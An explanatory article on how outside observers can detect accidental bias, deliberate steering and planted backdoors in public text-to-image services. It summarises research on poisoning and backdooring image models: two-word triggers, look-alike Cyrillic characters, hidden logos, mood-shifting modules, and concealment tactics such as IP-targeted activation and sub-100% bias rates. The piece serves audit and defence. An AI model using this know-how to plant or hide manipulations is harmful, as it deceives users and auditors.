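# Detecting bias and backdoors in public text-to-image tools from their outputs alone

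## How public image generators work and what each observer can see

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many people use one inside a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and others use a dedicated site such as Midjourney. The model is the trained neural network that produces the picture. The service is the model plus the company's software around it, which rewrites requests, blocks some of them and checks the results. Judging the tool by its pictures means judging the whole service, and bias in the pictures can come from any part of it.

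A prompt specifies only part of the image. "A doctor reading a book" fixes a person, an object and an action, but leaves open the doctor's sex, age and skin colour, the book's title and the colour of the wall. The service has to fill in these unspecified attributes every time, and its choices can be skewed even when every image matches the prompt.

### One prompt, from text box to picture

A user submits the doctor prompt through a web page, an app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the service. In a chat product, a language model processes the text first and determines whether the message calls for a picture. Earlier messages and images in the conversation can also shape the request, so two people who type the same five words may submit different requests.

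In the next step, prompt revision, the language model rewrites the request, often at much greater length, before the image model gets it. In an example from OpenAI's documentation for its image tool, a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals should look cute, in a heartwarming style. With the doctor, the rewrite might specify a woman in her fifties, a white coat and a sunlit office. An accurate image model will then follow those details as instructions. Users typically cannot turn prompt revision off, and web interfaces do not show the revised text, according to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026).

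Safety filters operate at several points. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a safety report published with the release, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) screen each request before it reaches the image model. Another safety model then checks all the text and images going into the image tool and, later, the finished picture. OpenAI kept this arrangement for Images 2.5 in September. A request for a doctor with a book should pass every check, but for more sensitive prompts the filters determine which pictures the user never receives.

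In the classic design used by Stable Diffusion and its relatives, the text then goes to a text encoder, a network that converts words into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings. The image model works from those numbers through a process called diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures, and the image model learns to predict the noise so that it can subtract it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while the encoded prompt steers each step towards a doctor and a book.

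The leading services of late 2026 now work somewhat differently. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, its models before gpt-image-2 first produce image tokens, which are small coded pieces of a picture. OpenAI bills for its newer models by the image token too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and live web search and can produce several images from one prompt. Google builds image generation into its Gemini language models under the name Nano Banana. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation* page, the Gemini 3 image models run a reasoning stage that API users cannot disable, and they generate up to two interim images to test the composition. Depending on the service, the request for a doctor may therefore lead to a written plan, a web search and a trial image before the final picture, and each step could introduce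 a slant.

If the finished picture passes the last check, the service marks and delivers it. Google embeds a digital watermark, SynthID, in every image. OpenAI uses an invisible watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from. These marks help establish which service made a picture, but not whether anything skewed it.

### Why the same prompt gives different pictures

A diffusion model starts each picture from random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. Midjourney's *Seeds* page gives the range as 0 to 4,294,967,295, and the service picks a new seed at random unless the user supplies one. Repeating a prompt for a doctor with a new seed therefore produces a different doctor. A generator that builds pictures out of tokens varies its output by drawing each token at random, according to probabilities learned in training.

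Prompt rewriting is another source of randomness. Google's Imagen models, which the company has since shut down, could return a different rewritten prompt for every picture. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* shows a single request for a Van Gogh-style painting of a raccoon in formal clothes rewritten as two long paragraphs, one with a tuxedo and the other with a black jacket.

So what a service holds for a given prompt is a distribution, a range of possible pictures of which some are likelier than others. The share of pictures that show a given attribute is the bias rate, and every stage can move it. If *r* stands for a revised prompt, the chance that the doctor comes out as a woman is

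$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{woman} \mid r)$$

where the sum runs over every revision that the language model might produce. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the revision step writes "female doctor" 40% of the time and "male doctor" 10% of the time, and leaves the sex open in the remaining half. Suppose also that the image model follows explicit instructions but draws a woman in only 20% of the open cases. The service then shows women in 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 50% of its pictures. Someone counting pictures finds perfect balance, although the image model on its own is nowhere near it. An output filter can shift the count again: if it wrongly blocked a fifth of the pictures of women and none of the men, the share of women among delivered pictures would fall to 0.40/0.90, or about 44%.

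A manipulation changes the distribution of images a service produces, and a single picture is only one draw from that distribution. If a service shows doctors as men 50% of the time, about one in sixteen sets of four images will show only men by chance. Manipulations are easier to detect when they add something that almost never appears by chance. A single unrequested company logo on a doctor's coat already looks odd, but an observer still needs to know how often such logos normally appear, which requires more than one image.

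Fixing the seed removes some of the randomness. Midjourney recommends it for testing changes to a prompt and describes seeds as 99% identical in version 8.1 of its model. But the company also warns that a seed may stop working as expected after a break, and that seeds are unreliable in its faster Turbo mode. A different image of a doctor from last week's seed is therefore poor evidence that anyone has changed the model.

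### Who can see what

How much of this machinery an observer can inspect depends on their position.

| Observer | Images | Original prompts | Revised prompts | Seeds | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user, who types prompts and gets a few images at a time | Their own | Their own | Rarely | On some services | No |
| Platform operator, a company offering image generation to others | All its customers' | All its customers' | If the API returns them | If the API exposes them | Often neither |
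| Outside auditor: a researcher, journalist or regulator | As many as the budget allows | Their own test prompts | If the API returns them | If the API exposes them | Only what the developer publishes |
| Provider, which trained the model or controls the service | All | All | All | All | Both, if it trained the model |

End users, auditors and many operators have output-only access, also called black-box access. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting tampered image models, defines this as having the prompt and the resulting image but not the model's architecture, its training data or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). An operator that runs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download, can also set seeds and examine the weights, but it may still not know what the training data contained.

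The operator has the advantage of volume, because its logs can hold thousands of real requests, including ones that no tester would think to try. An auditor can instead control the test, submitting the doctor prompt a thousand times under fixed settings if the budget allows. OpenAI's listed price for a square image from GPT Image 2 is $0.006 at low quality and $0.211 at high quality, so a thousand images cost $6 or $211. However, the cheaper run measures only the low-quality setting, and the high-quality setting may have a different distribution.

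API access also varies a good deal between companies. OpenAI's image tool returns the rewritten prompt in a field named `revised_prompt`, which OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists as optional. With GPT-Image-1.5, Urman and colleagues could choose which language model revised the prompt. OpenAI's guide lists output options such as size, quality and file format, but no seed. OpenAI lets API customers pin a dated snapshot of a model, so tests on different days can use the same version. When a filter blocks a request, the error may give the stage (input, output or unknown) and a broad category such as violence, but not the classifier's scores.

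Google's API lets developers view the "thoughts" behind a Nano Banana picture, including text and interim images. Google's older Imagen models were easier to test in some respects. Developers could turn off prompt rewriting, or read the rewritten prompt if the original had fewer than 30 words. According to Google's *Generate deterministic images*, the same seed and inputs always produced the same pictures if the watermark was off. The Nano Banana models that replaced Imagen always apply the watermark and return one picture per request, according to Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*.

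Midjourney is unusual in letting ordinary users set a seed and copy the seed of any picture they have made. xAI, by contrast, has become less open. Urman and colleagues had planned to include its generator in their study, but around March 2026 the company's API began returning an empty string instead of the revised prompt.

Providers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. Once a provider retires a model whose weights it never published, outsiders can no longer repeat tests on it, such as a count of the doctors in its images.

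### Scoring pictures by machine

Checking a thousand pictures of doctors by eye is slow, so testers use other models for much of the work. One common tool is CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. The CLIP score is the similarity between the two lists, usually the cosine of the angle between them. A higher score means that the picture as a whole fits the text better. Pictures of a male and a female doctor, each with a book, can score about the same against the prompt, so the score is a weak guide to attributes that the prompt left open.

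A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. A tester can ask "Is the doctor a woman?" about every picture and compute the bias rate from the answers. Li and colleagues use such yes-or-no questions and convert the relative weight the model gives to "yes" and "no" into a confidence between 0 and 1. Vision-language models also have their own errors and biases. Urman and colleagues used one to describe every picture in their study. They read 150 of the descriptions and found none that added cultural details absent from the image, though they call this check informal.

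A manipulation detector is measured by its recall, the share of manipulated cases it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. When manipulation is rare, most alarms can be false even if both rates look good. For example, if an operator has 100,000 prompts and 100 of them trigger a manipulation, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

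## Accidental bias, deliberate steering and backdoors

Suppose an auditor finds that 81% of a service's pictures of a doctor reading show a doctor with dark skin, compared with only 18% of a similar model's. These percentages don't show what caused the difference. The model may have learned the association from its training pictures, the company may have written a rule about who appears in pictures of doctors, or someone may have planted the behaviour without telling the company. The pictures could look the same in each case, but the first would call for better training data, the second for a published explanation, and the third for a search for whoever tampered with the model.

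Accidental bias comes from training data. A model picks up whatever usually accompanies a word in its training pictures, whether or not the captions mention it. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, on pictures that all included the same toy, with captions that left it out. When they asked for plain scenes such as a campfire, the toy appeared in all of their sample pictures. They had included the toy on purpose, but a model learns accidental regularities in the same way. If most photographs with "doctor" in the caption show men, the model will tend to draw men when asked for a doctor.

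Researchers have measured many such skews. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite one study in which both Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's early DALL-E tended to draw men, more so for some occupations than others. In another, more than 80% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of detainees showed dark-skinned people, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population.

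In deliberate steering, the provider chooses what to show where the prompt leaves something open. It can steer through its instructions for revising prompts, its filters or its selection of training pictures. It may want to vary the people in its pictures, keep a house style, avoid lawsuits or please an advertiser. None of this is improper in itself, because a picture of a doctor has to show some skin colour, and a provider that accepts whatever the training data produced has also made a choice.

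A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Li and colleagues require a backdoored model to produce pictures that match the request on ordinary prompts, which means routine tests find nothing wrong, and to produce whatever the attacker specified when the prompt contains the trigger.

Insiders, suppliers and outsiders can all plant a backdoor. An insider works on the model directly. A supplier can be anyone whose files a company or hobbyist downloads. *When LoRA Betrays* describes a backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an existing model to a new purpose and that people share widely on open platforms. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes one in the program code that comes with a model, so clean training data offers no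 protection. An outsider, who needs no access to the model, can publish doctored pictures online, hoping a developer will collect them for training.

### Cause, intent, scope and disclosure

| | Accidental bias | Deliberate steering | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Regularities in the training data | A rule, filter or training choice by the provider | A hidden change to the data, weights or code by someone else |
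| Intent | None | To shape the pictures, for good or bad reasons | To shape the pictures without the provider's consent |
| Scope | Any prompt that touches the learned association | Often a broad class, such as all pictures of people | Only prompts that contain the trigger |
| Disclosure | Sometimes, once the developer or an auditor has measured it | Anything from full to none | None |

Someone with only the pictures can investigate just one of these rows, scope, by changing the prompt and counting again. Evidence of cause and intent is in training files, company records and people's memories. Checking disclosure requires reading what the company has published.

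Scope is also a limited clue, because whether a detail persists across prompts shows how strong an association is but doesn't show who put it there. Li and colleagues build on the observation that when the rest of the prompt changes, unrequested details often vanish if they come from ordinary model bias but persist if they come from a backdoor. That seems right for their example of ordinary bias, an unrequested tree, but it is less convincing for social biases. If a model has learned to depict doctors as men, it will keep doing so after almost any change to the rest of the prompt, because the word "doctor" is still there. A backdoor can also be inconsistent, and some of those below affect only about half of the pictures.

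### Cases near the boundaries

In *On the Fairness, Diversity and Reliability of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) test a model with a backdoor that makes it return a Coca-Cola (the target) whenever someone asks for a "drink" (the trigger). They call backdoors an extreme form of bias and classify such models as "intentionally-biased", in contrast to models that absorb their biases from large, uncurated datasets.

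Suppose a provider secretly arranged the same behaviour under a paid brand deal. Steering is a more useful label for this than backdoor, because the company made the decision, can reverse it and has to answer for it. A security researcher could still fairly call it a backdoor, since it meets both of Li and colleagues' conditions. The secrecy makes the steering deceptive but doesn't change who is responsible. If an employee took the money and hid the arrangement from the company, however, it would be an insider's backdoor, even though the trigger word and the resulting cans of Coca-Cola would be the same.

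A diversity rule that users did not ask for is also steering. Such a rule might add a sex or an ethnicity to any prompt that asks for a person without specifying them, possibly to offset accidental bias. Whether the rule is good is separate from whether the provider disclosed it. If the provider publishes the rule, users can object or write more specific prompts. Users who don't know about it may ask for a doctor and attribute the rule's effects to the model itself.

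The rule might apply only to a list of occupations, which would make its scope as narrow as that of many backdoors. The technique doesn't distinguish deliberate steering from a backdoor either. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted hidden biases as an attack in *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, and they note that the same methods could make pictures of key professions more representative.

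Providers can also know about an accidental bias and leave it alone. If a company's own tests find that nine in ten of the doctors its model depicts are men, and it releases the model anyway, the bias is accidental only in that it came from the data. The company has chosen to keep it, so the disclosure row matters as much as it would for a rule.

The case is harder when a developer unknowingly passes on someone else's manipulation. Jang and colleagues manipulated a model to add a logo to its pictures, then trained a fresh model on those pictures, and the new model drew the logo too. If a second company had done that training, its staff would not have intended to add the logo, and its records would contain no instruction about logos. An investigator who examined only that company would conclude that the bias was accidental, even though whoever manipulated the first model had planted the logo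 deliberately.

Scope can depend on the user as well as the prompt. Huang and colleagues built an add-on module that changes the mood of a model's pictures. They describe three ways it could get into use: an insider slips it in during development, a service provider adds it to an API without telling customers, or someone shares a modified model online. In the terms used above, the provider would be steering and the other two would be tampering, though all three would use the same module. They add that a provider could switch it on only for certain IP addresses, the numbers that identify a user's internet connection. An auditor connecting from any other address would then get clean pictures for every prompt.

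Researchers use the word "backdoor" inconsistently. Jang and colleagues reserve it for attacks that need direct access to a model's weights or the software around it, and call their own method data poisoning. Naseh and colleagues call their method a backdoor, although it also works through doctored training pictures. The presence of a trigger is what matters to someone looking at outputs, so it is clearer to use "backdoor" only for manipulations that have one and "planted manipulation" for the whole family.

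### What planted manipulations do to a picture

*Rickrolling the Artist* (2023) put a backdoor in the text encoder, triggered by a look-alike character in the prompt. *BadT2I* (2023) showed that a limited amount of extra training could plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion. *VillanDiffusion* (2023) extended backdoors to diffusion models that work with or without a text prompt. According to a short history in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), later methods have mostly tried to reduce the resources an attack needs or make it harder to notice, and one edits a model without any training or data.

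In the crudest manipulation, a trigger in the prompt produces the same image every time, whatever else the prompt contains, as in *VillanDiffusion*. A user who asked for a doctor and got an unrelated picture would notice at once, but might assume it was a glitch.

Other backdoors change only one element of the picture. Some swap an object, so that a request for a dog produces a cat in an otherwise faithful scene. Some add a patch, a small image the attacker chose in advance, and others change the style of the whole picture. Li and colleagues treat these three and the fixed picture as the four mainstream types. They compared CLIP scores for normal and manipulated pictures, and the scores separated clearly for the fixed pictures of *VillanDiffusion*. The scores overlapped heavily for attacks that alter only an object or a style, because most of each picture still matched its prompt.

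The attacker's target can also be harmful content. *Architectural Backdoors* pushed pictures towards nudity or violence in tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, another open-weight model. One of its triggers was a Cyrillic "о", which looks identical to the Latin letter on screen, so a user could read the prompt carefully without noticing it.

All of these manipulations produce something that conflicts with the prompt or goes visibly beyond it. When a tool skews an attribute that the prompt leaves unspecified, each image can still fit the request, as both a dark-skinned doctor and a light-skinned one fit a request for a doctor. Attackers can plant similarly inconspicuous changes without any trigger, such as a logo on a backpack or a slightly gloomier expression on a face. Li and colleagues' four types do not include these subtler manipulations, which are the hardest to recognise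 in any one picture.

### Two ordinary words as a trigger

Naseh and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planted such skews with a composite trigger made of two common words, a noun plus a verb or adjective. The attribute should appear much more often when both words are in the prompt and at about its usual rate otherwise. Ordinary users can therefore set off the manipulation by accident, for example by typing "a doctor is reading a chart for the patients". A Cyrillic letter, by contrast, seldom gets into an English prompt unless someone puts it there.

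The researchers altered copies of Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL by training them further on a small set of doctored examples. They estimate that this would cost an attacker only $10 to $15. Some of their six targets were political, some social and some whimsical. For example, the words "president" and "writing" in a prompt could make one model show a bald president in a red tie and a separate model show a yellow wall.

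They first made 1,000 pictures for each target from a single prompt, using different seeds. On average, about 94% showed the planted attribute, and for some targets all of them did. But real users don't all type the same sentence, so the main test used 300 prompts for each target, split equally between short, medium and long. They made 20 pictures from each prompt, so each bias rate is based on 6,000 pictures. LLaVA, a vision-language model, labelled the pictures. In a check on 500 images, its answers agreed with human judgements 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% of the time for Einstein's top hat.

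| Words in the prompt | Planted attribute | Bias rate, clean model | Bias rate, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" and "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| "president" and "writing" | Bald president with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| "president" and "writing" | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| "Einstein" and "writing" | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |
| "Chinese" and "eating" | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |

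The sixth target was a female professor in prompts with "cinematic" and "professor".

These effects are large for an auditor with thousands of pictures, but less obvious to someone who gets four at a time. With the doctor backdoor, a set of four would contain 3.2 dark-skinned doctors on average instead of 0.7, which a regular user might notice. With "Chinese" and "eating", it would contain 2.8 old people on average instead of 1.8. In this case, the clean model already had a strong accidental bias towards old people, and the backdoor added to it. An auditor who found the 68.8% rate of old people and knew about the accidental bias could easily blame the training data for all of it.

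Naseh and colleagues see the incomplete effect as an advantage for the attacker. Users would be more likely to notice if every triggered picture showed the planted attribute, so the attacker wants a rate well above the clean model's but below 100%. CLIP scores don't reveal the backdoor either. On the researchers' scale, the doctor pictures averaged 20.2 for the clean model and 20.1 for the backdoored one, and the Einstein pictures averaged 19.9 for both.

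A shift of five or six percentage points for a particular pair of words is ordinary in a clean model, and only a much larger one suggests a backdoor. In the clean models, dark-skinned doctors appeared in 13.2% of pictures when the prompt had only one of the two words and in 18.2% when it had both, while yellow walls fell from 19.9% to 13.5%. The prompts themselves may explain part of this, since a language model wrote all of those with both words, while many of the others came from real users. The backdoored models also showed some extra bias when just one of the words appeared.

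The team trained two of the backdoored models further on up to 50,000 clean examples, and the bias rates fell but stayed above those of the clean models. A company that adapts a downloaded model with its own clean pictures therefore cannot assume that this removes an existing backdoor.

In this experiment, the researchers themselves tampered with Stable Diffusion models that are now several years old. Their results show that such a backdoor is feasible and cheap in an open-weight model, but they are not evidence that any public service contains one.

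### Logos and moods with no trigger

Jang and colleagues described an attack that needs no trigger. In their scenario, a company hides its logo in the pictures of an attractive dataset and uploads the dataset to a site where people share training data. Someone else trains a model on it, asks for a backpack on a sunny hill, and gets a backpack with the logo on it. The logo fits the object and the style of the scene, so it looks like part of the design.

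The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion XL with eight invented logos. They varied the share of doctored pictures in the training set, then used an automatic logo detector to measure how often the logo appeared in new pictures generated from a range of prompts that never mentioned it. The logo appeared in 10.5% of the output when 25% of the training pictures were doctored, 25.6% when half were, and 45.0% when all were. The corresponding figures for a second training set, tarot cards for teaching a model an artistic style, were 14.3%, 21.3% and 39.7%. The average CLIP score on the first dataset was 0.313 after training on the doctored pictures and 0.314 after training on the originals.

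An attacker could plausibly doctor a quarter of the training data used by a hobbyist who downloads one small dataset and trusts it, but much less plausibly that of a company that collects hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Tying the logo to particular prompts makes the attacker's job easier. When the researchers put the logo only on backpacks, doctoring 5% of the training pictures was enough to get it into 48.5% of the backpack pictures. This is one reason to expect a manipulation in a large model to have a narrow scope.

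The original model could not draw an invented logo, so a few sightings are good evidence that it came from the later training. But the logo is hard to spot. If every picture has a 10.5% chance of containing it, about 64% of four-picture sets would have none. A user who did get one might take it for the kind of meaningless emblem that image generators often put on bags and shirts.

Huang and colleagues' module alters the encoded prompt before it reaches the image model, making the picture slightly more negative or positive without adding a fixed visual sign. In one example, a girl stands with her arms crossed. The positive version relaxes her arms and gives her a smile, while the negative version keeps the pose but makes her face more serious. In other pictures, the mood shows in the weather, the background or what a group of people is doing. The researchers call this implicit bias, in contrast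 to explicit biases such as skin colour, which have a recognisable appearance. They also show cultural and religious versions.

For the main test, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures from 1,000 neutral captions about people, with and without the module. A newer version of LLaVA compared each altered picture with the original and classified it as more negative, more positive or about the same. As a baseline, it also compared pairs of pictures from the unaltered model, and classified the second picture as more negative in 14.4% of pairs and more positive in 6.7%. The negative module raised the "more negative" share to 80.2%, and the positive module raised the "more positive" share to 83.7%. The CLIP score was 0.363 without a module, 0.364 with the negative module and 0.360 with the positive one.

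Unlike the bias rates above, these percentages measure how often a machine judge detected a difference in mood between two pictures side by side. An ordinary user never has the unaltered picture for comparison. The percentages also rely on one model's classifications of emotion, which is harder to label than a top hat. The researchers therefore also ran a small study with human judges, who mostly agreed about the negative mood but were no more likely to pick out the altered picture as the biased one.

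The effect carried over to subjects on which the researchers had not trained the module. With the negative version, LLaVA judged 95.1% of animal pictures and 89.2% of natural scenes to be more negative than the originals. The effect also carried over to other kinds of generator. For MUSE, which builds pictures from tokens, the share judged more negative rose from 10.8% to 91.2%. Two existing methods for removing bias barely helped on Stable Diffusion, leaving the share at 78.2% and 79.6%. The second method also made the pictures match their prompts much less closely.

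Huang and colleagues also tried adding gloomy or cheerful adjectives to the prompt itself. This produced more biased pictures than the module did, with 89.1% judged more negative and 98.0% more positive, but it also made them look much less like the originals. If a service steered its pictures this way, the adjectives would be visible wherever its API returns the revised prompt. The module works on the encoded prompt, when there is no longer any text to change, so a customer who checked the revised prompt would find no sign of it.

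## What people notice in the images they receive

The manipulations that planted a logo, a mood or a dark-skinned doctor barely changed the CLIP scores, but a person might still notice a change that automatic scores don't reflect. Researchers who build these attacks expect that most people won't. They argue that users judge a picture by whether it matches their prompt, and that a well-made manipulation changes only what the prompt left open, so the picture would pass the user's check.

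Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) made this argument most directly in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, an early version of their paper on composite triggers. They wrote that users of image services care mainly about how well the picture matches the text, and tend to overlook everything else as long as the match is good. They didn't test this on people in that version, nor did they test their related claim that a bias rate close to 100% would give the manipulation away. Their human judges only checked LLaVA's labels, and the researchers left the effect on users' beliefs to future work. In the abstract of the final version, they make the narrower claim that biased pictures are hard to detect "without knowing that bias in advance". Experiments by other teams support this claim better than the broader one.

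### What the prompt check covers

The CLIP scores support the claim about manipulations, at least for single pictures. But a manipulation is easier to notice when the user writes a long, detailed prompt than when the prompt leaves as much open as "a doctor reading a book". Someone who asks for a bareheaded Einstein writing a letter would see a planted top hat as an obvious mistake.

Some planted changes are also large. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA described the original picture as a bus travelling through a mountain landscape and the gloomier version as the same bus being towed by a flatbed truck. Both pictures contain a bus and a road, but someone who wanted one for a travel brochure would reject the second.

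Users can probably catch crude manipulations, such as a cat in place of a dog, by checking the picture against the prompt. The same check works on training data. According to *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, most existing backdoor attacks depend on training pictures that don't match their captions, which often makes the attacks easy to detect.

However, the argument requires the stronger claim that users check only whether a picture matches the prompt. People also choose pictures that suit their taste and purpose, so the brochure designer would reject the towed bus. But the designer would probably blame bad luck and generate another picture. To suspect manipulation, they would have to remember rejecting other gloomy pictures and wonder why there were so many. So users may well see a planted detail without realizing that anyone planted it.

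### Looking for tampering without a description

Jang and colleagues tested whether people could find their hidden logos in training pictures. They asked participants to imagine preparing a dataset for a model and warned them that some of the pictures had been edited. Each participant looked at 50 pictures one at a time, 25 of them originals and 25 with the same logo inserted. For each picture, participants either accepted it or gave a reason for rejecting it, such as poor quality, a mismatch with the caption or signs of manipulation. Only rejections for signs of manipulation counted as detections.

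The participants flagged few of the doctored pictures. They easily spotted the tampering in a comparison set, where the researchers had pasted logos of a similar size in random places. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that followed the same instructions, flagged the doctored pictures slightly more often than people did. But it flagged the originals at a similar rate, so its flags were nearly useless for telling which pictures had been doctored.

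Half of the pictures contained the same logo, but participants had little reason to compare them because the task was to judge each picture separately. The researchers also made the logo harder to notice by favouring visually complex scenes and dropping pictures, such as snowfields, where it stood out too much. Participants saw edited training pictures, which someone using a finished service never sees. The logos in a trained model's own output could be easier or harder to spot.

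Huang and colleagues gave their participants the easier task of comparing two pictures side by side. Both pictures came from the same prompt and seed, but the researchers had altered the mood of one. They assigned 20 pairs to each of 24 people, who first chose the picture more likely to contain an implanted bias, then the one that better reflected a specified bias, such as a negative mood. Participants could also answer "not sure". The researchers used this order so that the second question would not reveal what to look for in the first.

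The study covered three ways of changing the mood. The crudest added adjectives to the prompt. The second applied the same shift to every encoded prompt. The third, the full version of the module, adjusted that shift to suit each prompt.

| How the mood was changed | Chosen as biased: altered picture | Chosen as biased: original | Not sure | Chosen as negative: altered picture | Chosen as negative: original | Not sure |
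|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives in the prompt | 57.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 75.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| Same shift for every prompt | 47.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 72.8% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Shift adjusted to each prompt | 35.8% | 35.7% | 28.5% | 67.3% | 8.9% | 23.8% |

(The published figures for adjectives on the second question add up to only 98%.)

With the full module, people judging which picture had been tampered with chose the untouched one as often as the altered one. But when they picked one picture as more negative, it was the altered one 88% of the time.

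The wording of the first question may explain some of this. A smile could be an implanted bias just as easily as a frown, so someone who saw both faces clearly still had no way to know which one the model would have produced on its own. The result therefore shows that seeing a change is not enough to identify tampering, even with the original alongside, which a user of a public service doesn't have. It doesn't show that the change was invisible. The study was also small, with at most 480 judgements per question for each method, so the true rates could differ by several percentage points even though the measured rates were 35.8% and 35.7%.

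### Checking for a feature someone has named

People are much better at confirming a manipulation, by checking pictures for a feature that somebody has already described, than at noticing one without being told what to look for.

In a second test, Jang and colleagues showed people the logo and then asked whether each picture generated by their manipulated models contained it. People said yes 85% of the time, and so did GPT-4o.

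That 85% shows that the planted logos were usually visible to someone who knew what they looked like, but it doesn't measure how well people detect logos in general. The researchers used only pictures in which their automatic detector had already found the logo, so someone who answered yes every time would have scored 100%. They also told participants that they "must find a logo or a symbol hidden in each image". In the 15% of pictures where people disagreed with the detector, they may have missed the logo, or the detector may have reported one that wasn't there.

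Naseh and colleagues' labelling check is also an example of confirming. Their judges found a dark-skinned person in 89.0% of the pictures from one attack and a top hat in 73.4% of those from another. A top hat on Einstein is easy to see, but it is hard to think of checking for hats when the planted feature could have been a yellow wall, a red tie or anything else the prompt didn't mention.

A tip-off can therefore help an ordinary user a lot. If a newspaper reported that a service was adding a certain emblem to bags, customers could check their old pictures and find it within minutes. Finding a few examples is much weaker evidence when the feature also appears in images from clean models. Naseh and colleagues' clean model sometimes put Einstein in a top hat, so a user looking for hats would eventually find one in an untampered service too.

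### Seeing the same detail again

People could become suspicious of an odd detail if they see it repeatedly. Jang and colleagues found some evidence for this with GPT-4o. It missed many doctored training pictures when shown them one at a time. When shown several in one conversation and asked about the set, it could spot the repeated logo, and once it had found the logo in one picture, it found it consistently in later ones. Combining four pictures into a single image also helped, although GPT-4o still missed some of the doctored pictures.

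The researchers describe this as a simple experiment and give examples rather than detection rates. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at spotting a logo in a single picture. But sets of pictures should help people for the same reason. An emblem on a backpack looks like a design choice, but it needs another explanation if it also appears on a mug and a shop sign.

An individual user may wait a while for that second sighting. None of these experiments measured how many pictures people need to see before they become suspicious, but the logo rates give a lower limit. At the 10.5% rate from the quarter-doctored training set, a user who spotted every logo would see the first after about 10 pictures on average and the second after about 19. A user who overlooked half of them would need about 38 pictures to notice two, and would have to remember the first. At the 45.0% rate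 from the fully doctored set, a user who spotted every logo would need only four or five pictures to see two.

The way a service presents its pictures can also affect whether people notice manipulation. A grid of four pictures makes comparison easy, but Google's current image models return one picture per request. Someone who stops at the first acceptable picture may never see two manipulated pictures together.

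Attackers can also make repetition less obvious. Jang and colleagues suggest keeping the logo small and in the background, because people tend to look at objects in the foreground. They also recommend not altering the lettering on tarot cards, since people notice changed text immediately. A mood is even harder to recognise as a repeated pattern, because it might appear as a frown in one picture and a dark sky in the next.

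### Skews that look normal

A social skew can be even harder to notice than a logo if it matches what people already expect. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion XL to make 100 pictures for each of 12 occupations. At least three-quarters of the pictures for every occupation fitted the gender stereotype. For example, only 2% of the pictured software developers were labelled as women, compared with 20.3% of software developers in the United States.

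Suppose a user asks this model for a software developer and gets four men. At the model's 2% rate, about 92% of sets would contain no women, but so would about 40% of sets from a model that matched the US workforce. The user would have to know roughly what share of US developers are women, and see quite a few sets, before the pictures looked wrong. Someone who works in the occupation or belongs to the missing group might have a better idea of what to expect.

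A bias rate near 100% probably won't always give a manipulation away, because the rate matters less than how far the pictures depart from what the user expected. Sim and colleagues cite an earlier test in which every picture of a flight attendant showed a woman. Many users would probably find four pictures of female flight attendants unremarkable, whereas four pictures of Einstein in a top hat would look strange.

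The team then ran three studies with a total of 1,881 US participants. Most used a simulated image generator and were told they were evaluating a prototype. Participants picked prompts from a menu, received four pictures for each, and counted how many looked like real photographs. In some groups, all four pictures for every occupation fitted the stereotype, for a total of 48 pictures. Other groups saw a milder skew, equal numbers of women and men, only pictures that contradicted the stereotype, or only objects such as books and phones.

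Judging a picture's realism, like checking it against a prompt, directs attention away from who appears in it, which makes the set-up fairly close to ordinary use. But the researchers mainly wanted to know how the pictures affected participants' attitudes and what mix participants wanted, so the main results do not show how many noticed the skew.

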